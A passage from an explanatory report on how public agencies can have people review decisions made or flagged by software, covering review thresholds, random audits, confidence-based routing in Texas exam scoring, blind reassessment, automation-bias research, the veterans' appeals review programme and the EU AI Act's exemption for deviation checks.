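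The rest of the argument, that the number of flags falls and courts mistake this for better quality, is an inference. Papagianneas, who worked mainly from official accounts of how the platforms should operate, says the platforms' effect on judges' behaviour is unknown. None of these studies compares judgments from before and after a court introduced alerts. Wu Yuhao's data cover seven years in which courts were adopting such tools, but the published results combine all the years.

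Even if the differences between judges had shrunk over that time, the judgments might be no more accurate, as with Mashaw's imagined quota. To find out, a court would need to audit a random sample of cases. The auditors would decide each case without seeing the program's prediction, then count the cases in which the judge should have departed from past practice but did not.

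## Which decisions should people review?

The deviation score ranks decisions from the most suspicious to the least. How many of them staff should reassess depends on how much harm an error does, how much work a review takes and how many reviewers there are. Reviewers also have to spend some of their time on decisions that the program did not flag, so that the office can find out which errors the program misses.

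### Setting the threshold

A reassessment is worth its cost if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the decision is wrong, q is the probability that the reassessment corrects the error, L is the loss if nobody corrects it, and c is the cost of the reassessment. The break-even probability is therefore c / (q × L). Suppose a reassessment takes an hour and costs the invented benefit office $50, a wrong decision costs $1,000 on average, and staff correct every error they come across. Staff should then read any decision with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If they correct only 80 per cent of the errors in front of them, the figure rises to 6.25 per cent.

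The deviation score differs from this probability. A refusal with a score of 0.90 may have a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, or a 6 per cent chance. The office can estimate the chance by grouping decisions by score and counting the errors that staff find in each group. The table shows these estimates for the earlier example, in which the program flagged 4,140 of 100,000 decisions and 1,200 of the flagged ones were wrong.

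| Decisions in order of score | Number | Wrong | Share wrong | Review cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, highest scores | 500 | 300 | 60% | $83 |
| Flagged, next highest | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | $111 |
| Flagged, next | 1,240 | 300 | 24% | $207 |
| Flagged, lowest scores | 1,400 | 150 | 11% | $467 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | $1,250 |
| All others | 90,860 | 600 | 0.7% | $7,572 |

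If each error costs $1,000, the threshold is in about the right place. The threshold should depend on the share of errors among the last decisions added, not on overall precision. If the office lowered the threshold to take in the next 5,000 decisions, overall precision would be 15 per cent, still three times the break-even figure, but those 5,000 reviews would cost $250,000 and prevent losses of only $200,000.

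Often the number of staff sets the limit instead. If one reviewer can check 1,400 files a year, two could cover the first three rows of the table and find 1,050 errors. A third reviewer would cost $70,000 a year and find another 150 errors, which would otherwise cost $150,000. A manager can show this calculation to whoever controls the budget.

The least reliable of these numbers is L, the loss from an uncorrected error. It has to cover money paid out wrongly, hardship for people refused wrongly, and the cost of any later appeal, and no formula gives the right weight for hardship. But an office that picks a threshold without estimating L is still assuming some unknown value for it.

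### Refusals and approvals

Where only refusals can be appealed, a wrong refusal has some chance of correction later and a wrong approval has almost none. This affects the loss from leaving each kind of error alone. For a wrong refusal it is

L = (1 − a) × H + a × D

where a is the share of wrong refusals that appeals put right, H is the loss if the refusal stands, and D is the cost of the appeal and the delay. With H at $3,000, D at $1,000 and a at 20 per cent, L is $2,600, and staff should read any refusal with more than a 1.9 per cent chance of being wrong. If a wrong approval costs $1,000 in public money, the break-even figure for approvals is 5 per cent. Refusals then need the lower threshold, even though they can be appealed. If wrong approvals typically cost $5,000, the figure for approvals drops to 1 per cent and the order reverses.

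An office that overrates its appeal system will review too few refusals. If it assumes that appeals correct 80 per cent of wrong refusals, L falls to $1,400 and the break-even figure nearly doubles, to 3.6 per cent. Many people with good claims never appeal, so the lower value of a is probably more realistic.

The same deviation score can also imply different error rates for refusals and approvals. Staff might find that 30 per cent of refusals with a score of 0.90 are wrong, but only 10 per cent of approvals with that score. The office should therefore estimate the two rates separately. Because nobody appeals approvals, it will have to check a sample of them itself.

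Different thresholds can also shift overall outcomes. If staff reassess only approvals, every correction turns an approval into a refusal, so the office becomes harsher even if each correction is right. Ho and colleagues cite a 1984 case in which a federal court criticised a Social Security review programme for an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". The court suggested the agency was using the programme to reduce the number of awards, not necessarily to improve quality. An office with two thresholds would do well to publish its reasons for them.

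### Where the cases come from

A high deviation score is only one reason to send a decision to a person. Each way of selecting cases finds some errors and misses others.

| How the office selects cases | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| High deviation score | Departures from a settled pattern | Errors that the comparable cases share, and errors in unusual cases |
| Low model confidence | Borderline cases | Errors about which the model is confident |
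| Stratified sample | Errors in kinds of case that the office already suspects | Problems that nobody thought of |
| Random audit | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |

Model confidence is the deciding program's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A program that applies fixed rules to a form produces no such estimate, so selecting cases by low confidence works only for statistical models. This method selects mainly close calls that the deviation score does not flag. Many of the claimants in these cases will be like Mashaw's marginal claimant, so reviewers may change many outcomes without correcting many errors. A model's confidence can also be high for a case unlike any in its training data.

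A stratified sample deliberately draws more cases from some groups than from others. The Social Security Appeals Council, for example, samples some decisions at random and others by their issues and facts, but not by which judge or office decided them. Ho and colleagues warn that a sample chosen by some feature of the claim may consist mostly of one sex or ethnic group. They also warn that adjudicators may take more care over the kinds of case they expect reviewers to check and less over the rest. Software developers could likewise test mainly the rules that the sample covers.

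An office that samples this way must weight the results before it estimates the total number of errors. Suppose it suspects trouble among 5,000 unflagged claims from self-employed people. It reads 500 of those and finds 20 errors, then reads 500 of the other 90,860 unflagged decisions and finds 3. The estimate is

(20/500) × 5,000 + (3/500) × 90,860 = 200 + 545 = 745 errors

Simply pooling the samples, 23 errors in 1,000 files, would give about 2,200, roughly three times too many.

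In its 2021 recommendation, ACUS advises agencies to consider combining several methods. It considers reading every case impractical for agencies with a high volume. Mashaw also argued against reading every case, and Ho and colleagues repeat his argument that an agency that already corrects every error one by one feels less pressure to fix the causes. With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on decisions with nothing wrong. The Board of Veterans' Appeals still used this method, drawing a random 5 per cent of its original decisions for more than 15 years.

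### What a random audit can establish

In the running example, the program left 95,860 decisions unflagged, of which 800 were wrong. The office does not know the second number. It draws 1,000 of these decisions at random, has staff decide them again, and finds 8 errors. The best estimate of the number missed is

(8 / 1,000) × 95,860 = 767

Another random 1,000 might easily have contained 5 errors or 12, so the office also needs a range. The standard 95 per cent interval for the error rate runs from 0.35 to 1.57 per cent. If the true rate were 0.35 per cent, a sample would contain 8 or more errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 1.57 per cent, a sample would contain 8 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates by 95,860 gives between about 330 and 1,500 missed errors. Since staff found 1,200 errors among the flagged decisions, recall is between 44 and 78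 per cent.

That is a wide range, but before the audit the office could not rule out a recall of 10 per cent. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many files.

| Files audited | Errors found | Missed errors, 95% interval | Recall | Cost at $50 a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 90 to 2,700 | 31% to 93% | $12,500 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 330 to 1,500 | 44% to 78% | $50,000 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 525 to 1,080 | 53% to 70% | $200,000 |
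| 10,000 | 80 | 610 to 950 | 56% to 66% | $500,000 |

The audit is a very expensive way to correct errors, since each one costs over $6,000 to find. It is useful because the office can act on the estimate, for example by moving the threshold or replacing the program. An audit of 1,000 files is probably enough to reveal a program that misses most errors, but even 10,000 files would be too few to tell whether a new version has raised recall from 60 to 65 per cent. An office can pool several years' audits into a larger sample if neither the software nor the rules have changed much.

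Finding no errors in a sample would not prove that there are none elsewhere. By a common rule of thumb, if auditors find no errors in n files, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. For 1,000 files that is 0.3 per cent, which still allows for almost 290 missed errors. The calculation also depends on the auditors recognising errors when they read them. If they overlook a quarter of the errors, the estimate will be a quarter too low, however many files they read.

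The selection must be random, as German tax law requires for some of the cases officials check. If staff skip thick files or replace those that are hard to obtain, the interval is no longer valid.

### The same threshold, very different workloads

A threshold that suits one version of a program may be useless for the next. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers. Yorke counted a label as accurate if it matched the one human coders had already given.

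Yorke compared eight configurations that different organisations might reasonably choose. They varied, for instance, in whether the instructions included examples and whether the model reasoned step by step before it answered. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight, flagging any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9 per cent of outputs in one configuration and 41.0 per cent in another. At those rates, an office with 100,000 decisions would have either 900 or 41,000 files to review, depending on the configuration it chose.

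| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration, the rule worked fairly well. The published figures imply that about 55 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong, and that it flagged about 65 per cent of all wrong labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged at most 3 per cent of wrong labels, because nearly every output had a score close to 1.

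The cause may be that Yorke's procedure read the score at one point in the model's output. When the model reasons first, that point can come before the final answer, so the score may have little to do with confidence in the answer. Yorke therefore does not conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident, and the study covers only one model and one task. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake and take a low number of flags as good news. The safest check is to remeasure the accuracy of unflagged outputs after every change to the model or its instructions.

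Another option is to run several configurations and have people review the cases where the configurations disagree. In Yorke's data, the configurations disagreed on 291 of 1,199 questions. The default configuration was wrong on about 173 of those, so flagging disagreements would have had a precision of 59 per cent. It would have missed the 191 questions on which all eight configurations gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one. Some of the labels that differed from the human coders' may be defensible. For example, the configurations were split on a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis, which could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

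### Exam answers in Texas

Texas has used routing by confidence on a very large scale since December 2023. An automated scoring engine marks the written answers in the state's STAAR school tests, and people also score at least a quarter of them. The engine learned from answers that people had already scored. It does not compare each score with similar past cases, so the Texas figures are evidence about routing, not about deviation scores.

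The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that an automated engine scored 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts, and 28.2 per cent of them then went to human scorers.

| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual wording or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

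The human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final. To measure confidence, the contractor trained a separate model to predict whether the engine's score would match a person's. The agency sends the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence to human scorers. The actual share was higher because the contractor retrained the engine during the scoring period, and an answer went to a person if its confidence was low under either version.

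A threshold based on rank avoids the wild swings in workload that Yorke found. Its disadvantage is that the share of low-confidence answers stays about the same whether the engine is good or bad. The random sample is what shows how good the engine is. These are the average results for short answers:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and human scorer agree | 87.1% | 72.5% |
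| Two human scorers agree | 84.8% | 78.9% |

The engine's scores differed from human scores about twice as often on low-confidence answers, so the routing finds the harder ones. But people also disagreed with one another more often on these answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that these answers are often on the border between two scores. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of the two scores to give.

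Roughly 60 per cent of disagreements between the engine and the scorer were on answers about which the engine was confident, and people review those answers only when they are selected at random. The low-confidence group made up about 18 per cent of short answers, counting those already in the random sample, and the engine and the scorer disagreed on 27.5 per cent of that group. This accounts for about 5 of the 12.9 percentage points of disagreement overall.

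The agency also used the human scores to judge the routing. When the engine flagged an answer for containing too many unfamiliar words, people nearly always gave it a zero, as the engine would have done. The agency may therefore stop sending those answers to people. The random sample left out the essays that got an automatic zero, about one in ten, mostly for having fewer than nine words or for copying the passage. It therefore provides no evidence on whether those zeros were fair.

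The system has saved money, though published counts of scorers conflict. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and needed fewer than 2,000 the next year. An agency representative told the Austin Chronicle that the number fell by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

Since December 2025, Texas has also selected essays by how much an error would affect the student. Texas Education Agency (2026) describes an automatic rescore, done by hand, for students whose total is within one point of the next performance level. A one-point error matters far more there than in the middle of a band, so this is a sensible use of reviewers' time. But the rescore can correct only points that were wrongly withheld, so a student who is just above the boundary because of a mistaken point keeps the higher level.

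Requests for rescoring also skew toward scores that look too low. Under Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the school district pays $50 if the score does not improve, so districts have no reason to question a score that looks too high. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores Dallas challenged went up. That figure cannot be used as the error rate for all answers, because the district chose which ones to challenge.

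In 2026 an annual review found wrong scores on answers that were a number, a word or a short phrase. The Texas Tribune reports that the corrections raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The engine had not scored any of these answers, so its confidence measure could not have flagged them.

### Keeping some cases away from the machine

Texas's random sample is close to prospective benchmarking, which Engstrom and Ho proposed. An agency adopting an AI tool would have staff decide a random set of cases without it, then compare the results with those of the cases in which the tool was used. In an ordinary audit, the reviewer may simply go along with the finished decision, but staff deciding the benchmark cases have no machine decision to follow.

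The invented office could have staff decide 1,000 random claims while the software processes the same claims without showing staff its results. If the software gets 20 wrong and staff get 30 wrong, they will differ on up to 50. A senior official then reads only the files where they differ and decides who was right. The office learns something about the accuracy of both, but misses any case where both made the same mistake. With so few errors, the difference between 20 and 30 could be chance, and the office would need a larger sample to say which was better.

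Engstrom and Ho see other uses for the benchmark. As claimants and circumstances change, fresh human decisions show when a model trained on old data has stopped working well. An agency can test a contractor's software against the benchmark even if it doesn't know how the software works. Staff who keep deciding cases also keep the skill to do so. An office that compares decisions with past cases gets a further benefit, because its archive keeps receiving decisions that the software did not make. At 1,000 a year, these would build up slowly, and many claims would have few close matches among them.

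The main drawback is that claimants in the benchmark group miss any benefit the tool brings. If the software is more accurate than staff, some of them will get a worse decision because they were randomly assigned to that group. Engstrom and Ho accept this because an agency can't know in advance whether a tool works as intended.

The human decisions may also be less independent than they seem. Staff who have worked with a tool for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, and so overlook the same errors as the tool. Engstrom and Ho recommend including people with substantial experience from before the tool was introduced, which will become harder as those people retire. Staff who fear for their jobs might take unusual care over benchmark cases to make the software look bad, and those who like it might take less care to make it look good. Having teams decide the cases would make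 it harder to skew the results in either direction.

Engstrom and Ho do not specify how many cases an agency should set aside or how often. They also doubt that many agencies will start doing this on their own, because agencies have more reason to advertise a tool's successes than to look for its failures. They suggest that Congress or the President could require benchmarks, or that courts could treat decisions made with an untested tool as arbitrary.

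## How should reviewers reassess a flagged decision?

A reviewer should normally decide a flagged case before seeing what the software decided, and a second person should settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the software. This order guards against automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, although experiments differ a good deal on how strong that bias is. The order makes little difference, however, if reviewers lack the time to read the file or the power to change the outcome. At an American appeals board for veterans, nearly 15 years of review by skilled attorneys had no appreciable effect on the outcomes when its decisions were appealed.

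### Choosing the reviewer

People find it hardest to catch mistakes that require knowledge of the rules. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of the numbers with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors that broke the reporting rules, although every screen listed the rules. Benefit software can read every figure correctly and still apply the wrong rule, so a reviewer needs to know the law well enough to decide the case themselves.

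Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The sceptics rejected more correct answers but were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Hiring reviewers by their attitude to AI is impractical, but an office could add files with known errors to each reviewer's queue and see who finds them. Reviewers should also come from outside the team that maintains the software, since every correction reflects badly on that team.

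### Blind reassessment

In a blind reassessment, the reviewer gets the claim and the supporting documents but not the software's decision, the deviation score or the comparable cases. Showing the reviewer the software's decision and asking whether it is right is quicker, but the decision can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. *First Impressions* (2026) tested whether order matters when people rate a product after reading an AI summary and a set of user reviews. The summary swayed ratings more when it came first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. The effect on benefit claims may be larger or smaller, because a product rating has no right answer, but showing the software's decision last adds little work.

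Blind reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the invented office reassesses 1,000 flagged decisions and 290 of them are wrong, the same 29 per cent precision as before. Assume, for illustration, that reviewers who see the software's decision correct 65 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 3 per cent of the right ones, while reviewers who work blind get 10 per cent of all cases wrong.

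| | Reviewer sees the software's decision | Blind, and the reviewer's decision stands | Blind, and a second reviewer settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 189 | 261 | 235 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 21 | 71 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 122 | 100 | 62 |
| Readings of a file | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,332 |

The second reviewer reads only the 332 files on which the first reviewer and the software disagree, and removes most of the first reviewer's mistakes. Without that step, blind reassessment reduces the number of errors only if

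e < p

where e is the reviewers' own error rate and p is the share of decisions that were wrong to begin with. Among 1,000 decisions drawn at random, only 20 would be wrong. Blind reviewers would correct 18 of them and spoil 98 of the others. In a random audit, a single blind decision should therefore never replace the software's.

It is also hard to keep reviewers blind to the software's decision. Reviewers who know that a file is flagged, and that most flags concern refusals, can guess that the software refused the claim. The office can make guessing harder by mixing in the files from its random audit. With 1,000 audit files added to the 4,140 flagged ones, about one file in five has no flag.

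### Showing the reason for the flag

Once the reviewer has recorded a decision, the office can reveal the software's decision, the reason for the flag and the comparable cases. The reviewer then has to avoid deferring to either the program that refused the claim or the one that flagged the refusal as a possible mistake. About seven in ten flags are wrong, so a reviewer who trusts them too much will overturn correct decisions. In the experiment described earlier, experts called more prescriptions inappropriate when they could see the program's score.

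Giving reviewers a reason they can check is safer than giving them a score. For example, the notice might show that the office granted 95 of the 100 most similar claims and that this claimant, unlike those 95, has no rent contract. It should link to the past files and to the page where the contract ought to be.

The best recent evidence for this approach comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where people made all the decisions. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this review on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It gives a recommendation on each of seven requirements and quotes the passages that support it. The researchers randomly assigned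 66 law students to work with or without the assistant, and each student reviewed 12 cases.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent about 26 per cent less time on it. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. For example, they made 62 per cent fewer errors when checking whether evidence supported the balance owed. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided.

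Part of the improvement came from following the assistant's advice, since the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, though the difference could be due to chance. The study's website also marked any requirement still unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have put the unaided students at a disadvantage because they were slower.

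The experiment did not test whether students do better if they decide first. But Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier study of 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries did not help. An office could therefore show reviewers the relevant passages at the start and withhold the recommendation until they have decided.

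### Time and effort

Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case and have to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of around 55 pages. The research assistants who prepared the study's answer key took 14 minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although the researchers found defects in 6 that should have ruled out a judgment. Reviewing the benefit office's 4,140 flagged files would take 276 hours at four minutes each, or 966 hours at 14 minutes each. If the office has only 276 hours, it would probably do better to flag fewer files by raising the threshold, so that staff can read each one properly.

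The effort of disagreeing matters as well as the total time. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer. This group rejected fewer answers, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A benefit reviewer who can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a page to overturn it is likely to overturn fewer refusals. Asking for a short written reason in both cases would remove most of the difference in effort.

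### The veterans' appeals experiment

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals against decisions on their benefits, mostly for disability. Human judges make all its decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' drafts for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that failed on further appeal.

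Drafts were selected for review at random, so Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (*Quality review of mass adjudication*, 2019) could compare reviewed drafts directly with the rest. They used internal records on nearly 600,000 cases to measure how often veterans appealed and how often the higher court reversed decisions or sent them back. Review had no appreciable effect on either rate.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two aims. The Board reported an accuracy rate to Congress, and every error that the reviewers recorded lowered it. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, says that the Board published rates between 91 and 95 per cent and counted errors extremely deferentially. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called free of error, the court sent back nearly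 three-quarters of them. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the failure was "likely by design". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the same researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) add that the programme served to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had been chief of the review office.

The three-quarters figure is not an error rate for all decisions, because veterans choose which ones to appeal, and the court often objects to a poor explanation without saying the result was wrong. But an accuracy rate of 94 per cent means the reviewers found an error in only about 6 drafts in 100, so even if judges had accepted every memo, the review could not have prevented most of the cases from coming back. The experiment also did not test whether the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, as it may have done, since they could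 not predict which ones the Board would draw.

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) describes the standard of review in more detail. It is testimony on a later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Board's reviewers look only for errors that are "undebatable", and a majority of them and their chief must agree before they can send the judge a memo, which the judge may ignore. The Board does not track whether judges correct the errors, and its officials doubted that doing so would be useful. The court was sending back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed, mostly because the explanation was inadequate, which is seldom an undebatable error.

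Pressure to finish cases can make matters worse. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Board decided 85,288 cases in 2018, up 62 per cent from 52,661 in 2017, and still reported an accuracy rate of 94 per cent. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has since raised the quota for the Board's attorneys again.

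A benefit office can avoid the Board's problem by asking reviewers two questions. Reviewers first decide what the claimant should get, without deferring to the software. They then say whether the original decision was wrong, and name the mistaken fact or misapplied rule. The office uses the first answer to settle the case and the second to measure precision. If the reviewer reaches a different outcome but cannot name an error, the office needs a fixed rule, such as keeping the result more favourable to the claimant. Someone outside the office should calculate the accuracy rate, because managers who publish their own rate have a reason to count few errors.

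### Can people do this job at all?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as policies expect. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts Green collected, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

In Green's view, an agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's output. Giving reviewers discretion to override an algorithm fails because people are bad at recognising when it is wrong, so they reject good advice and follow bad advice. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from algorithmic advice, they often did so to detain defendants whom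 the algorithm would have released. Policies that ask for meaningful human input rely on explanations, which can make people trust wrong advice more. They also rely on reviewers not trusting the algorithm too much, but overreliance persists even after training.

Green also argues, more generally, that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Yet agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those same staff to catch its mistakes. Requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes flawed software look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. When the police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial match, their chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

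Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. These studies are few, but they suggest that Green's conclusion is too general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Green concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

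The type of decision matters too. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, participants read the file of a defendant awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Participants could not look up whether a defendant would reoffend, but a benefit reviewer can look up the rent, much as the law students could look up the date of a last payment.

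Officials may also accept advice selectively, following it when it agrees with what they already believe. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments on this and on automation bias. The researchers compared how far people followed an algorithm and a human expert giving the same advice, and found no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal in the Netherlands over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert; if so, that alertness may fade.

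In a European Commission study, about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025). EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that they largely ignored the advice. Both can be true, since people who seldom follow advice may still fail to distinguish good advice from bad.

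Blind reassessment avoids part of Green's objection, because the reviewer decides the case rather than judging someone else's answer. Green says it can help to ask people for a preliminary decision first. The objection about false security remains. An office might keep using poor software because staff reassess 4 per cent of its decisions, even though 800 wrong ones never reach them.

Green therefore wants agencies to prove that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, outlines a suitable experiment that compares four arrangements: people working alone, people who see a prediction, people who see a prediction with linked evidence, and a system that passes on the cases it cannot decide. A benefit office could test the first three in a few weeks, using old files with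 known errors.

### Mixing drafts by people and machines

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, approach the problem from administrative law. Their example is a Danish municipality deciding whether a child's illness is serious enough for a parent to be compensated for lost earnings. They think a decision made with a machine's help should meet the same duty to give reasons as any other, and they want a senior official to sign every decision. Their proposal, developed further in a later version, has two forms.

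In the first approach, the municipality splits its cases at random. Software drafts the decisions in one group and caseworkers in the other. A senior official revises and signs all of them, and the software learns from the signed decisions. As with Engstrom and Ho's benchmark cases, the archive keeps receiving human decisions. This matters when, for instance, doctors begin to recognise a new illness, because a program that learned only from its own old decisions would keep refusing the affected parents.

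The second form is an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine's written answers from a person's. A caseworker and the software each draft a decision on the same case. The senior official does not know who wrote which draft, and bases the final decision on the more convincing one. The original paper proposes allowing decisions by software only if an official cannot immediately tell them from a person's.

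Hiding the source of each draft prevents the official from favouring the machine or a colleague. But the more convincing draft may just be the better written one, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong. The official also has little reason to look further if both drafts contain the same mistake. The test takes a lot of staff time because a caseworker still has to draft every decision, so it makes more sense for a selection of cases. The invented office could use it for disagreements in blind reassessment. At the rates assumed above, a senior official would compare two unlabelled drafts in about 1,400 of the 4,140 flagged cases.

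### After a correction

An error in one file often suggests that there are errors in others. Suppose a reviewer finds that the software left out a child who had turned 18 but was still at school. Staff should search for every decision involving such a child since the rule came into use, including decisions the program didn't flag. The search should use the facts that triggered the fault, not the deviation score. The office should then reopen the affected decisions without waiting for claimants to complain.

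Next, the developers repair the rule and run the old cases through the new version. The outcomes should change where the fault occurred and nowhere else. If a statistical model has no single rule to repair, staff can group the corrections by their facts to see where errors cluster, retrain the model on corrected decisions, and test it on audited files it was not trained on. The office also has to correct the outcomes in its archive. Otherwise, the wrong refusals remain among the comparable cases and lower the score of the next wrong refusal.

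The veterans' board collected data on errors but made little use of them. Curda found that the most common error from 2020 to 2022 was sending cases back to the benefits office unnecessarily, which made up 31 per cent of all errors in appeals under the newer rules. Officials had ideas about the cause but had not formally studied it. Another error fell from about 20 per cent of the total to 4 per cent, and officials did not know why. The board had also lost the original error counts for two of the four years the auditors examined.

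The office should also have two reviewers decide some of the same files separately, to find out how far a correction depends on who made it. Simple agreement can be misleading if most files have the same answer, so the office should calculate Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the Los Angeles study, the research assistants agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether evidence supported the balance owed, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Most of the files met the requirement, so the assistants would often have agreed by chance. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 84 per cent, since (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.50. Worledge and colleagues therefore had a third person read every file and used the majority's answer.

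Agencies can be reluctant to measure how often reviewers disagree. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) noted that the veterans' department accepted that equally competent adjudicators could decide the same evidence differently, but did not systematically measure how often this happened. In 2023 the Board still did not assess the consistency of its judges' decisions, and it disagreed with a recommendation to study it. If two trained reviewers often disagree about the same kind of claim, the rule may be unclear, as with the Social Security terms for mental impairments.

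## What does the law require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts some checks on human decisions from its strictest rules, but the exemption probably doesn't extend to checks on automated ones. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision, whether or not a program has flagged it. German and Finnish law add two quite different safeguards.

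### The exemption for detecting deviations

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally put a system in this class. They include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, marking students' work, helping judges apply the law and examining asylum claims, but not tax assessment.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The third, point (c), nearly describes an outlier check. The system must be intended "to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" and must not be meant to replace or influence "the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review". Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows.

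Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a teacher's grading. After the teacher has finished marking, a program compares the marks with the teacher's earlier pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. It might flag a mark of 45, for instance, if the teacher normally gives that kind of essay about 70. A person then has to look at the essay again before the mark can change. According to the recital, such a program carries less risk because it comes after a completed human assessment.

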